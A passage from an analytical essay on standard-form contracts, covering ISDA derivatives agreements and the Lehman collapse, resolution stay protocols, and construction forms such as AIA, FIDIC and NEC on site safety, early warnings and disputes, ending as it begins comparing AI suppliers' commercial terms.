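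Braithwaite, in *The Financial Courts*, follows thirty years of English derivatives cases, starting with that one, and finds no later shock on the same scale. Judges developed settled principles for interpreting the standard terms, building on the way English courts had long read standard shipping contracts. They gave weight to certainty for everyone using the same form, and appeal courts corrected the few disruptive rulings. Braithwaite (2012), in *Standard Form Contracts as Transnational Law*, argues that court decisions can strengthen a standard form, particularly when some of its users do not belong to the trade association. This makes sense, since an association has little hold over a firm that never joined it.

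The same approach served smaller users badly, because a consistent reading of a contract mostly helps people who understood it when they signed. By the time of the 2008 financial crisis, some small businesses had swaps attached to their bank loans. When they complained that banks had mis-sold them the swaps, they found it hard to win because judges were concerned about market stability.

### The right to withhold payment

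Close-out netting starts only when the trades end. The master agreement usually lets the party that has not defaulted decide when to end them, though the parties can agree in advance that bankruptcy will end them automatically. If ending the trades would mean paying the bankrupt firm, the solvent party has a reason to wait. Section 2(a)(iii) lets it stop paying in the meantime, because each party must pay only if the other has no continuing event of default.

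When Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank, collapsed in September 2008, several solvent firms used this clause. Four companies that owed money on swaps with its European arm neither ended the swaps nor paid. The administrators running the insolvent firm went to court to collect. Mr Justice Briggs held that the clause suspended the companies' duty to pay and that the duty disappeared on the swap's last payment date. ISDA thought this plainly wrong and got permission to argue its own reading on appeal.

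English judges had by then disagreed on several points (Clifford Chance, *The ISDA Master Agreement from here to eternity*, 2012). The Court of Appeal decided four such appeals together in *Lomas and Others v JFB Firth Rixson Inc. and Others* (2012), and ISDA (2012) reported that the court had essentially accepted its position on every significant issue. Under the ruling, the solvent party's duty to pay is suspended for as long as the other party's default continues, with no time limit. The debt survives, so the solvent party may have to pay if the default ends. In 2022 the High Court found that an event of default was no longer continuing once a counterparty's administration had ended.

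In New York the same clause had already produced a different result. Metavante Corporation had a swap with another Lehman company and would have had to make a large payment to end it. In late 2008 it bought a replacement swap and stopped paying Lehman. In September 2009 Judge James Peck ordered it to pay more than $6 million, including interest. *Lehman Bankruptcy Court Holds ISDA Swap Counterparty in Violation of Automatic Stay* (Ellenberg, 2009) explains his reasoning. American law exempts derivatives from the bankruptcy freeze to stop one failure from causing a cascade of others. That danger fades with time, so the judge held that a party must use its exemption fairly promptly, and that Metavante had lost its right to end the swap by waiting a year. He also held that the exemption covers ending and netting trades, but not withholding payment while they continue.

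Metavante appealed, according to CCBJ's *Enforceability Of Subordination Provisions In Synthetic CDOs*. GlobalCapital's *Metavante Ruling Preserves ISDA Safe-Harbor* reported that ISDA told its members the ruling left the exemption intact.

The English judges dealt mainly with what the clause meant, and saw no conflict with insolvency law. Judge Peck held that the American bankruptcy statute did not allow Metavante to use the clause. The common text therefore gave the parties a common rule only where local bankruptcy law allowed it. The rulings also disagree on policy. Withholding protects a solvent firm from paying money to a bankrupt one that may be unable to pay it back if the market turns, but it also lets the solvent firm keep money it owes while it waits to see whether the market moves in its favour. Reed Smith's *Section 2(a)(iii) the suspense continues* (2012) noted that proposals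 to change the clause were already being discussed.

### Whose rules are they?

ISDA's founders credit the form with creating the market. Malcolm Basing, ISDA's chair in the early 1990s, recalls that transaction costs fell and more dealers began quoting prices after the first standard agreement. The founders are praising their own work, but Gelpern, who is more sceptical of ISDA, also credits its standardisation with the market's growth. The US Justice Department has reviewed ISDA's later wording for replacing interest rate benchmarks that banks had manipulated. Arent Fox's *Association Counsel* reports that the department thought the change was unlikely to harm competition and could bring substantial benefits.

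Critics are mostly concerned with who holds this power. Biggins, in *'Targeted Touchdown' and 'Partial Liftoff'*, calls ISDA's system a highly successful private regulatory regime, but says it steers disputes towards courts that the industry regards as friendly. A footnote in the same paper quotes the law professor Frank Partnoy, who wrote that ISDA's lobbyist drafted important parts of the American derivatives law of 2000. Horst (2019), in *Transnationale Rechtserzeugung*, argues that a private body with this much effect on society needs legal duties to respond to society's demands. Credit derivatives pay out when a borrower gets into trouble, and a committee decides who has won and lost on them. Awrey (2015) quotes a complaint that ISDA picks the committee members with the greatest potential for conflicts of interest, and contrasts this with American sports leagues, which forbid referees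 to bet on games.

ISDA's membership has broadened since 1985. It began admitting customers in 1987, and in 2025 they made up 47 per cent of its members, compared with 21 per cent for dealers. But membership is a poor guide to influence. Gelpern found that the drafting committee had about 3,000 people, but only some of them, usually from dealers and the largest investors, did the work. The board had no non-dealer members until 2009, when three joined.

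The two cases are compatible because they concern different people. Dealers trade with each other in both directions, and none of them can know whether it will be the firm that fails or the one that has to close out the trades, so they have a reason to write even-handed terms. A model developer has less reason to do so, since it rarely buys on the terms it sells on. A common definition of a business day probably harms nobody, so it matters little who wrote it. The objection is much stronger for netting, which takes money from creditors who had no part in drafting the form. Gelpern suggests that before deferring to a trade group's reading of its own contract, a court could examine how representative the group is and how it makes decisions, much as it would with a public agency.

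## Did the derivatives master agreement spread systemic risk, and how was it repaired?

Regulators and dealers had long argued that close-out netting would stop one firm's failure from dragging down others, a danger called systemic risk. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, its counterparties (the firms on the other side of its trades) used the ISDA form's termination rights on an unprecedented scale. People who have studied the aftermath still disagree about whether the form contained the damage or added to it.

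### One filing, 733,000 terminations

Lehman traded derivatives through several subsidiaries, and its parent company had guaranteed almost all of the trades. Under the master agreement, a guarantor's bankruptcy is an event of default for the company it guarantees. When the parent filed for bankruptcy on 15 September, the counterparties of every guaranteed subsidiary could therefore end their trades, even if the subsidiary itself had not failed. Lehman's largest derivatives unit, Lehman Brothers Special Financing, did not file until 3 October.

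Fleming and Sarkar traced what happened next through the court filings in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*, a 2014 study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Lehman had more than 900,000 derivatives trades under more than 6,000 contracts. Dealers had held a special session on the Sunday to cancel offsetting trades, but they did little business. By 13 November, 733,000 trades had ended. About 80 per cent of Special Financing's counterparties terminated within five weeks.

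Firms that Lehman owed money had good reason to end their trades quickly, since prices were moving and they needed replacements. Firms that owed Lehman mostly kept their trades open and withheld payment, as Metavante did. Some parties had agreed in advance that bankruptcy would end their trades automatically, and those trades counted as ended on Friday 12 September. By Monday, when these parties would normally have bought new protection, they had already gone a weekend without any. Some tried to withdraw their choice of automatic termination, but the form makes it irrevocable.

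Mass termination can also destroy value that no counterparty receives. A dealer tries to hold trades that offset each other, so that it earns a margin whichever way the market moves. In a 2015 article, *Restructuring Failed Financial Firms in Bankruptcy*, Roe and Adams describe a dealer that pays $99 million for a future payment of euros worth $100 million and sells the same payment on for $101 million. If one customer ends its side, the dealer is left with an unhedged bet on the euro. To restore their positions, the dealer and that customer must each find a new partner and pay a new margin, which rises when a big dealer has just failed.

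Lehman's American brokerage lost money in much this way. It held exchange-traded contracts that largely hedged the group's private swaps. The parent's bankruptcy ended the swaps and left the hedges as outright bets. When the exchange forced a sale, the brokerage lost more than $1.2 billion.

Estimates of the total damage are weak. Roe and Adams write that Lehman's portfolio showed a paper profit of over $20 billion at the filing and lost up to $75 billion afterwards. But in the newspaper article they cite for the larger figure, it is the loss to the whole company from a chaotic bankruptcy, and Fleming and Sarkar use it that way too. Fleming and Sarkar also report a narrower loss of 70 per cent of derivatives receivables worth $48 billion, and an opposing view from a 2013 report by the US Government Accountability Office. On that view, the estate (what remained of Lehman for its creditors)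 lost little because the court later overturned some of the counterparties' inflated claims.

### Years of arguing over the price

Ending a trade requires at most a notice, but settling it requires an agreed price. Lehman's staff had to match their list of trades with each counterparty's, value every trade and negotiate the sum due. They had settled 6 per cent of the contracts by July 2009, 46 per cent by September 2010 and 84 per cent by the end of 2012.

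In a frozen market, the cost of a replacement trade was hard to determine. Buying and selling prices were far apart, and a firm could struggle to get quotations from three dealers, as one of the form's methods required. The 1992 edition also offered a looser method, which let a party make a reasonable, good-faith estimate of its own total loss. Nomura, a Japanese bank, had appeared to owe Lehman $484 million but later claimed that Lehman owed it $217 million. Lehman attributed the swing of about $700 million to Nomura's change from quotations to the loss method.

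The disputes were hardest with the biggest banks. In January 2011, thirty counterparties belonging to thirteen financial groups held about 817,000 of the 892,000 trades still unsettled. They had claimed about $21.8 billion, and Lehman's plan allowed them $10.3 billion. To avoid suing each bank separately, the estate proposed a common valuation rule based on the midpoint between buying and selling prices, plus a charge for risk. The rule would replace the valuation method in the ISDA form, which two of the groups, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, had helped to create.

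Lehman's trades at a London clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and collects collateral from both, fared much better. The clearing house held 66,000 of Lehman's interest rate swaps, with a notional value of $9 trillion. It closed them out within three weeks, and the collateral it already held covered the cost. Roe and Adams argue from cases like this that a failed dealer's trades are worth more if somebody can sell them in blocks. The comparison is a little generous to the clearing house, since it had standard trades and plenty of collateral.

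### What the form did and what the statute did

Most creditors of a bankrupt American company could not have done what Lehman's counterparties did. Bankruptcy law stops creditors from collecting while a court works out whether the business is worth more intact. It generally voids clauses that end a contract because one side is bankrupt, and it can make creditors return payments they received in the ninety days before the bankruptcy. Derivatives have exemptions from all three rules, called safe harbours.

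| What a counterparty could do | Basis in the contract | Why American law allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| End its trades because of the bankruptcy | Events of default | Exemption from the rule that voids such clauses |
| Reduce all its trades to one sum | Single-agreement clause and close-out terms | Exemption from limits on offsetting debts |
| Sell Lehman's collateral at once | Credit support annex | Exemption from the freeze |
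| Keep collateral it had received just before the filing | Credit support annex | Exemption from the ninety-day rule |

The exemption for ending trades protects a right that the contract has to create, so the form and the statute depended on each other. The parent's guarantee complicates this a little, because the freeze ordinarily protects only a company that has filed, and Special Financing did not file until October. Before then, its counterparties could arguably have ended their trades under the contract alone.

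Mooney (2014), in *The Bankruptcy Code's Safe Harbors for Settlement Payments and Securities Contracts*, traces how the statute grew. Congress began in 1978 with modest protection for commodity contracts, added securities in 1982 and added repos in 1984. (A repo, or repurchase agreement, is in effect a short loan in which a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day.) ISDA then told Congress that swap users feared a bankruptcy trustee might keep the profitable swaps and drop the rest, a solvent firm might be stuck in a losing trade while the court deliberated, and netting might not hold up. Congress addressed all three concerns when it extended protection to swaps in 1990. In 2005, after the near-failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998, it widened the exemptions again to cover repos on mortgages and netting across different kinds of contract.

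The contract is fairly easy to separate from the statute in law, but harder to separate historically, because the trade body that wrote the contract also asked for the statute that made it so powerful.

### Did the exemptions make the crisis worse?

Roe (2011), in *The Derivatives Market's Payment Priorities as Financial Crisis Accelerator*, argues that the exemptions did most of their harm in the years before the crash. A bank that expects to be paid even if its trading partner fails has less reason to study the partner's finances, charge it more or insist it hold more capital. Yet in 2003 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, praised this kind of private monitoring as far better than government regulation at restraining risk.

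The risk that exempt creditors avoid falls on everyone else. Other creditors could in principle do the monitoring instead, but many of them are insurance customers and bank depositors who cannot assess a derivatives portfolio. For the largest firms, the government that rescues them ultimately bears the risk.

Netting can itself add to systemic risk. It works only between the same two parties, so a firm gets the most from it by keeping all its trades with one dealer. That pushes business towards a few large firms, and by 2009 five firms held nearly 90 per cent of the industry's net credit exposure. Roe would still let parties net the two sides of a single swap, but objects to netting unrelated trades, including claims on a failing firm that a counterparty buys up before the bankruptcy. A ban on such netting would be hard to enforce, because a master agreement can combine unrelated trades into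 one sum.

The exemptions also reward counterparties that collect from a failing firm before others do. AIG, an American insurer, had promised to pay others if certain mortgage securities and company debts went bad. When it failed in September 2008, its financial affiliate had about $400 billion of these obligations, against total equity of about $100 billion. AIG's counterparties had not asked for collateral at the start, because it had a top credit rating and promised to post collateral if the rating fell. When the rating fell, their large collateral demands drained AIG of cash. An ordinary lender can't always rely on such a promise, because a bankruptcy court can take back collateral that a failing firm hands over shortly before bankruptcy. Derivatives counterparties could keep theirs, and Roe argues that this made them too comfortable dealing with AIG in the first place.

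The argument about incentives is strong, but it has little measurement behind it. The notional value of interest rate derivatives grew from $11 trillion in 1994 to about $430 trillion in 2009, while business debt grew less than threefold. Roe suspects that the exemptions contributed to such growth, but concedes that a growing market may have prompted the legislation instead. Roe also accepts that other causes of the crisis were probably more important, and that in a panic the exemptions can either stop failures from spreading or help them spread.

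Defenders of the system, such as Liew, Gu and Noyes, wrote in 2010 that Lehman's counterparties closed out their trades "smoothly" under the ISDA form despite the state of the markets. Fleming and Sarkar call this a misperception and cite the years of unsettled claims, but the two sides are partly measuring different things. Close-out limits contagion by letting solvent firms replace their trades quickly, and most of Lehman's counterparties did get out quickly. The slow settlement hurt those still owed money. Hal Scott adds that 24 of Lehman's 25 largest counterparties by number of trades had collateral agreements with it, though others dispute how much collateral Lehman posted.

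The clearest chain reaction in Roe's own account ran through ordinary debt. The Reserve Fund, a money market fund that savers treated as nearly as safe as a bank, held $785 million of Lehman's short-term IOUs. When the fund collapsed, the Treasury had to temporarily guarantee all money market funds. Roe responds that the exempt creditors had taken value that would otherwise have gone to lenders like the fund. That is probably true, but Lehman's insolvency would still be the main cause of the fund's loss, with the exemptions only contributing to it.

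Another objection is that the exemptions change little because big banks expect a government rescue and so ignore the risk of each other's failure. Roe replies that the Treasury let Lehman fail, and that the industry would hardly have lobbied for the exemptions so often if they were worthless.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since Mooney notes that even strong critics accept that there is a case for some special treatment. Roe and Adams no longer wanted to return derivatives to the ordinary bankruptcy rules, because a bankrupt firm with months to choose which trades to keep would also destroy value. They proposed a short pause, long enough to sell the portfolio whole or by type of product.

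### A pause, added by contract

Lawyers call such a pause a stay. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had already let American authorities take over a large failing financial company and stop its derivatives counterparties from terminating their contracts for one business day, during which the authorities could transfer the whole portfolio to another firm. Other countries passed similar laws, while Congress did not change the bankruptcy exemptions. But ISDA (2015) pointed out that it was uncertain whether a national stay would bind parties to a contract governed by foreign law. A fund trading with an American bank under an English-law agreement might have persuaded an English court to let it terminate immediately.

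Regulators therefore turned to ISDA, which wrote the contract. On 5 November 2013 the Bank of England and its American, German and Swiss counterparts sent ISDA a joint letter, which BaFin's *Joint initiative on derivatives* (2013) describes as a call to revise the master agreements commonly used worldwide. According to Business Standard, the letter said that ISDA could "play a pivotal role". ISDA (2013) replied that it had been discussing the problem with policymakers all year, and that one option was a standard clause for a short suspension.

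ISDA used a protocol, the method it had developed for the euro, to cover existing agreements as well as new ones. In October 2014, eighteen major banks agreed to sign it, including Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Nomura. Each accepted that the stays in another signatory's home country would apply to trades between the two, old and new, from 1 January 2015. ISDA (2014) expected this to put more than 90 per cent of the banks' outstanding derivatives, by notional value, under a stay.

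The banks signed voluntarily, but under pressure from regulators. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, called on all the largest banks to sign by the end of 2015, and its members committed to back this with regulatory or supervisory action (FSB, 2015). In November 2015, a replacement protocol kept nearly identical terms and extended them to repos and similar contracts. Twenty-one banking groups signed at launch, and by November 2024 ISDA listed 400 parties. Banks also sign for their subsidiaries, so the number of separate groups is probably much smaller.

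The banks' customers had less reason to sign. FindKnowDo's *ISDA Revises Universal Resolution Stay Protocols* reports that ISDA itself expected that investors such as funds would generally not sign the 2015 text. More than a thousand firms and other bodies had signed the euro protocol, which made everyone's contracts more certain. A stay instead requires a fund to give up a right against its bank, and the fund will never need the stay itself, as a failing bank would.

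American regulators solved this by making the banks responsible. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies required the largest banks to put stays into their contracts. As HSF Kramer's *US Resolution Stay Regulations Final Rules and ISDA Protocol* (2018) explains, the contracts also had to limit a counterparty's right to terminate because another company in the banking group had failed, which was how Lehman's counterparties got out. The rules did not bind customers directly, but JD Supra's *QFC Rule and Resolution Stay Protocol* explains that customers had to accept the new terms or stop trading with the covered banks. Compliance began on 1 January 2019, with a further year for small financial firms and companies outside finance.

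ISDA published a matching protocol in July 2018. A customer could renegotiate each contract with each bank, or pay $500 to send ISDA a single letter amending all its covered contracts with the regulated banks that had signed. ISDA (2018) based the text on the 2015 version because the rules gave such a protocol favoured treatment, which made a private document an official way to comply with a public rule.

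Credit Suisse, one of the original eighteen, came close to testing the stays in March 2023. The Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS instead of putting it into resolution, the official process for winding up or restructuring a failing bank, so the stays did not take effect. Nobody yet knows how courts in several countries would respond if thousands of counterparties tried to end their contracts despite the stays.

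In ordinary insolvency proceedings, the limit that ISDA describes applies to rights that arise because an affiliate has failed. It suits cases where the parent company fails but its trading subsidiaries stay solvent. Lehman Brothers Special Financing filed for its own bankruptcy eighteen days after its parent did, which gave its counterparties a separate ground for terminating their contracts.

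## How have construction forms divided responsibility for safety, warnings and disputes?

Builders have had national standard forms for about a century longer than derivatives dealers, and their forms deal with physical danger as well as money. The American Institute of Architects (AIA), a voluntary professional association, co-sponsored the first national American building contract in 1888 and has published its own forms since 1911. Its best-known form, A201, contains the general conditions of the contract between the owner who pays for a building and the contractor who builds it. *The Architectural Profession Responds to Construction Management and Design-Build* (Sweet, 1983) attributes the forms' success partly to architects being well placed to suggest a contract to the owner. The forms are also familiar and much cheaper than a lawyer's draft. In 1978 Sweet surveyed users in Northern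 California and Wisconsin and found that they left the text largely unchanged.

FIDIC, the International Federation of Consulting Engineers, has published forms for international works such as dams and highways since 1957. In Britain, the Institution of Civil Engineers launched the New Engineering Contract (NEC) in 1993, partly because drawn-out claims under the older forms were giving clients poor value. *Early Warning Notice Contract Procedure* (Smith, 2018), a master's dissertation by a commercial manager on London's Crossrail railway, notes that project managers drafted the NEC instead of lawyers. The NEC's first clause requires everyone to act "in the spirit of mutual trust and co-operation".

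Unlike ISDA's founders, who wrote a contract that they would sign themselves, the AIA's architects wrote one for two other parties. Their contract gave the architect powers and duties on site without making the architect a party, which caused difficulties when workers were injured.

### How the architect stopped supervising

The AIA's 1915 text gave the architect "general supervision and direction of the work" and authority to stop it when necessary. The basic division of duties stayed much the same until the 1960s, according to *How have the architect's responsibilities changed?* (2012), a post on Constructive Thoughts, an American specification writer's blog.

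An injured worker in the United States generally cannot sue the employer, because workers' compensation replaces the lawsuit with limited payments. A worker who wants full damages has to sue someone else, and an architect with a contractual duty to supervise was an obvious choice.

Willie Day worked for a plumbing subcontractor at a hospital in Greenwell Springs, Louisiana. The architects' specifications required a pressure relief valve on the hot water boiler. The subcontractor left the valve out and tested the boiler without telling the architects. The boiler exploded and scalded Day to death. His widow won damages from the architects at trial, and the court of appeal increased them. The Supreme Court of Louisiana reversed the award and dismissed the suit in *Day v. National US Radiator Corporation* (1961). Constructive Thoughts introduces the case as one in which an architect was liable,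 and only later reports that the architects won.

The architects had promised the owner "adequate supervision" and "frequent visits to the work site". The court read this as a promise that the finished building would match the plans. Since the architects had no control over the subcontractor's methods, they had no duty to Day to inspect the boiler during installation. They had also approved a parts list that omitted the valve, but the court found that the list was only for ordering equipment and that the subcontractor had not relied on it to install the boiler. The majority added that it would have ruled differently if the architects had known of the installation and stood by during an unsafe test, though one judge refused to endorse that remark.

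Although the architects had won, they had lost in two lower courts first, and the AIA soon began to rewrite their duties.

| Edition | Change to duties on site |
|---|---|
| 1963 | The architect makes "periodic visits" and need not inspect exhaustively or continuously |
| 1966 | The contractor is "solely responsible" for construction methods, and the architect is not responsible for safety precautions |
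| 1970 | The power to stop the work passes from the architect to the owner |
| 1976 | The architect loses the power to remove the contractor's site superintendent |

The 1970 change followed a second case, about an accident under the older wording. In May 1960 a contractor was enlarging a school gymnasium in Maroa, Illinois, and had propped up the old roof on steel scaffolding columns. The roof fell while ironworkers were removing its permanent supports, injuring three of them. The architects had not specified the temporary supports in detail, calculated their load or inspected them. They argued, with the support of several architects' associations, that these tasks were the contractor's responsibility.

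In *Miller v. DeWitt* (1967), the Illinois Supreme Court accepted that the architects had no duty to choose the method of support. But the contract gave them general supervision and authority to stop the work, so the court held that they had "the right and corresponding duty" to step in if they knew or should have known that the supports were unsafe. It upheld verdicts totalling $125,000. The Arkansas Supreme Court read similar words differently in *Walker v. Wittenberg, Delony & Davidson, Inc*, holding on rehearing that a duty to supervise and inspect did not oblige architects to enforce the contractor's safety promises to the owner.

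The AIA could have kept the architect's power and changed only who paid the damages. The Illinois court allowed the architects to seek reimbursement from the contractor because the contractor's fault might be active and theirs only passive. An indemnity clause can promise this reimbursement in advance, but contractors resist such clauses. Sweet records that the Associated General Contractors, the main contractors' trade body, opposed the AIA over one in 1966. Removing the architect's power was the easier way to reduce liability. Sweet's article opens with a one-act play in which Frank Lloyd Wright returns from the dead to find that "general supervision" has become "periodic observations", which his office manager says was "because we were getting sued by workers".

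The effect on injuries is hard to establish. Philo (1969), in *Revoke the Legal License to Kill Construction Workers*, reported more than 2,700 deaths a year on American building sites and blamed courts for shielding owners, contractors and architects from lawsuits. Philo was a lawyer who wanted more such suits. As evidence that sites could be safer, Philo cited the chemical company DuPont, whose accident rate would have meant 45 deaths a year if it had applied nationally. The comparison suggests that a determined owner can prevent many accidents, but it is little evidence about architects, and it predates the 1970 edition. Congress also passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, so a fall in deaths afterwards would not show what effect the form had.

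The change makes sense in principle, because the contractor chooses the methods and is on site every day. *The 2017 AIA Changes* (Cobleigh, 2019), written by an AIA lawyer, says that the institute tries to give each risk to the party best able to control it. But the architect was often the only trained observer on site who did not profit from building faster or more cheaply. Courts have still held architects responsible when they voluntarily involved themselves in safety (Constructive Thoughts), so an architect who spots a hazard has a legal reason to say nothing.

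The newer wording has held up in court. Gustavo Bonilla was demolishing part of a building in New Orleans when a vault ceiling collapsed and badly injured his neck and back (LGWM, *Louisiana Supreme Court Clarifies Limits on Design Professional Duties*). The trial court dismissed his claim against the architect, an appeal court revived it, and the Supreme Court of Louisiana dismissed it again (ConstructionRisk, *Architect Not Responsible for Site Safety*, 2024). That decision, *Gustavo Bonilla v. Verges Rome Architects* (2024), went further than its 1961 predecessor. Richeson reports in *Louisiana Supreme Court Holds Architect Has No Duty to Safeguard Third Parties* that the architect had no duty to protect Bonilla even if it knew of the danger, because its contract gave it no responsibility for methods or safety.

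Lund, a lawyer at Phelps Dunbar, quotes a term in the Bonilla project's contract that required the contractor to name someone "whose duty shall be the prevention of accidents". The same words appear in the Maroa gymnasium contract and in the AIA's 1970 form. Contractors continued to make this promise for more than sixty years, but over that time the architect's role in enforcing it disappeared.

### Early warnings and the price of silence

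The NEC form requires the contractor and the project manager, who runs the contract for the client, to notify each other as soon as either becomes aware of a matter that could raise the price, delay completion or a key date, or impair the finished works. This includes matters caused by their own mistakes. The notice must be in writing and separate from other messages, so a note in the minutes of a meeting is not enough. The project manager enters it in a register, and either side can call a meeting to look for ways to avoid or reduce the problem.

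The list of matters that trigger the duty does not include injury. A loose guard rail that threatens a worker, but not the budget or the schedule, therefore does not clearly trigger it, though a serious accident would usually cause delay. Smith's suggested notice template adds health and safety.

A party that fails to warn can also lose money under the contract. Suppose a contractor finds signs of an uncharted gas main, a risk that the client has agreed to bear. Moving the main now would cost £20,000, but the contractor says nothing for two months, and by then the cost is £80,000. If an experienced contractor could have given an early warning, the project manager prices the event as though the contractor had done so. The contractor receives £20,000 and bears the other £60,000. Crossrail used a version of the form under which the client pays the contractor's actual costs and the two share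 any saving or overspend against a target. Under that version, the project manager can also refuse to pay any cost that arose only because the contractor failed to warn. If the project manager fails to give an early warning, the client is in breach and the contractor can claim compensation.

Smith examined ten of Crossrail's largest contracts over three years and found that each averaged between 2 and 18 early warnings a week. Contractors sent 82 per cent of them. Across all of Crossrail's contracts, project managers reduced the price because of a missing warning in only 57 of 27,421 compensation events, the contract's term for changes and risks that the client pays for. Of those reductions, 46 were below £50,000.

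Smith also interviewed ten experienced users, five from each side. Nine thought people sent notices to protect their commercial position, often about things that had already happened. Seven thought notices covered trivial matters, and six thought the penalties did harm. But half expected things to get worse if the penalties were removed and not replaced. Smith concludes that the threat of a penalty is enough to produce defensive notices, even when project managers rarely impose one.

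That is plausible, but a simpler explanation also fits the data. Contractors do the physical work and see most problems first, so they would send most of the notices in any case. Project managers may rarely have applied the penalty because contractors nearly always gave warning. The interviewees knew Smith, who worked for the client, and the study did not measure whether the warnings prevented losses. Smith also cites a 2014 study by Meng, which found early warning systems on 87 of 97 projects and concluded that they improved performance.

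The number of notices can still be a problem. Smith estimates that a weekly meeting of two to three hours can properly deal with about four new notices, and that contracts above £100 million tended to produce more. Smith proposes limiting compulsory warnings to future matters above a set sum and capping the penalty. A money threshold makes sense for controlling costs but would suit safety badly, since a hazard may seem to carry little financial risk until somebody is hurt. It would suit an AI incident clause badly for the same reason.

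### When late notice forfeits the claim

Many construction contracts also contain a stricter notice clause, called a time bar, for claims about events that have already happened. The AIA's 1970 form gave a contractor 20 days to give notice of a claim for extra cost, and a late claim was invalid. FIDIC's 1999 edition allowed 28 days from when the contractor knew or should have known of the event. A contractor who missed the deadline lost both the extra money and time. FIDIC's 2017 edition applied the deadline to the client's claims as well.

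The NEC form has a time bar as well as an early warning clause. Under the 2005 edition, a contractor generally had eight weeks to give notice of a compensation event. In the gas main example, a contractor who failed to give early warning would still receive £20,000, but one who missed the eight-week deadline would normally receive nothing, even if the late notice caused the client no loss.

The early warning penalty is proportionate to the harm that failing to warn causes, while the time bar is simpler to apply and harsher. A time bar lets the client know early what a project is likely to cost and preserves evidence while memories are fresh. It also encourages contractors to send a notice about anything that might become a claim. Clients can rely on the time bar even when they knew about the event all along, unless the contract provides or a court rules otherwise.

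Twelve senior construction professionals were interviewed for a 2016 Kingston University dissertation. According to NEC's summary, they thought the time bar helped to keep disputes small. They also said it was a common mistake to believe that a contractor must give an early warning before it can claim compensation. That misunderstanding may explain some of Crossrail's defensive notices.

### Who judges the dispute

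Since 1911, every edition of the AIA's general conditions has made the architect the first judge of claims between the owner and the contractor. The parties follow the architect's decision while they appeal, so that work can continue. AIA (2007) records complaints from both sides. Some contractors doubted that an architect could be impartial while the owner paid the fee, especially when a claim blamed the architect's own design. Some owners wanted their architect to argue for them rather than be impartial.

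In 2007 the AIA began letting the parties name a neutral person, rather than the architect, as "initial decision maker". If they leave the space blank, the architect keeps the role. The AIA expected the architect to keep it on most projects, because a separate neutral is expensive and has to learn the design first. This default probably preserves the old arrangement on small jobs, where the parties have little time to think about it.

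The same edition also ended the arbitration requirement that had been in the AIA's forms since 1888. Industry groups wanted a choice, so the new agreements let parties choose how to resolve disputes by ticking a box. Parties who tick nothing go to court, because the AIA feared that judges would not treat an empty box as agreement to arbitrate.

FIDIC's forms long had the Engineer, an adviser whom the client hires and pays, decide disputes before they went to arbitration. The 1999 edition gave that job to a dispute board of one or three independent people. The board's decision binds both sides immediately, even if one of them goes on to arbitration. Under the 2017 edition, the parties appoint the board at the start of the project, and it helps them avoid disputes as well as deciding them.

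American tunnelling projects had used similar boards since the 1970s, generally to make recommendations instead of binding decisions. The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes the boards, has reported that well over nine in ten disputes brought to a board go no further. That is encouraging, but the figure doesn't compare these projects with similar ones that had no board. Clients who pay for a standing board tend to have large projects and a strong interest in finishing them, and many construction disputes settle without any board.

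The evidence for NEC has similar limits. Interviewees in the Kingston study reported fewer formal disputes than under other forms, though some thought small disagreements were more common because the contract brings problems into the open. Interviewees also said the parties had better records to show when a dispute went to an outside adjudicator. These are the impressions of people who chose to talk about NEC, and NEC had an interest in publishing them.

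### Scheduled revision, and the damage amendments do

The AIA revises its main forms about every ten years. Its latest full revisions came out in 1997, 2007 and 2017, and work on the 2017 revision began in 2013. With a fixed schedule, nobody has to be the first to change a clause and so signal that the old text was wrong. Lawyers gave the worry about sending that signal as one reason for leaving the pari passu clause alone.

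The AIA has used scheduled revisions to correct mistakes. The 1997 edition required parties to buy a new kind of insurance covering everyone on a project, but few did. The industry had already found it cheaper for the contractor to add the owner and architect to its own policy, and the AIA adopted that approach in 2007. It also removed a rule that kept an owner from combining its arbitrations against the architect and the contractor, which critics had called too protective of architects. But it kept a clause in which both sides give up claims for indirect losses such as lost rent, although owners objected that their own such losses were much larger than the contractor's. Scheduled revisions can also be slow. The failed insurance requirement stayed in the form for ten years, whereas the AIA published new editions after two, three and four years when its own members faced lawsuits in the 1960s.

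The AIA also decides whose objections count. According to Cobleigh, its drafting committee consists of architects (28 in 2007), and insurers' representatives attend the meetings. For the 2017 edition, the committee set out to learn the interests of contractors, subcontractors and owners, but its list did not include workers. Sweet watched an earlier revision and estimated that the AIA held 70 to 80 per cent of the bargaining power against the contractors' association. When the association threatened to withhold its endorsement, the AIA replied that it would publish anyway. It did accept some of the contractors' demands, including one to end the architect's power to remove the superintendent, a change that also suited the AIA.

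The parties to a project can change the terms a drafting committee has chosen. The NEC form allows for this in Option Z, and the Kingston interviewees described clients whose amendments left the original clauses "virtually meaningless". The interviewees were more worried about well-meant but badly worded changes that left people unsure of their duties. Some amendments also resemble the AIA's retreat from supervision. Crossrail, for example, amended its contracts so that a project manager who agreed to a contractor's plan for reducing a risk would not appear to take on liability for it.

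In 2019 FIDIC tried to limit changes to its standard forms with five "Golden Principles". Under these, parties should keep a fair balance of risk, allow reasonable time for notices and preserve the dispute board. The principles are only guidance. FIDIC can object when a client deletes the board and still calls the result a FIDIC contract, but a contractor who wants the job usually has to sign it.

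## What do AI suppliers' own terms say about safety?

Construction clients can rewrite a published form because contractors want the work, whereas most AI customers have to accept the supplier's terms. OpenAI's agreement for companies that use its models or build products on them took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on the company's developer forum. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current version 1 January 2026, and the clauses it quotes match the earlier text. Anthropic's equivalent, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, carries no date, but ConductAtlas records that it took effect on 17 June 2025.

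### What the supplier promises

OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. Otherwise it supplies them "as is", with no guarantee that outputs will be accurate or that it will correct defects. Anthropic also supplies its models "as is" and gives no warranty about how they perform. Both companies make customers responsible for judging whether an output suits their needs. Anthropic's customers must also warn their own users to check factual claims before relying on them.

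Both agreements cap what one side can recover from the other and contain indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses when an outsider brings a claim.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
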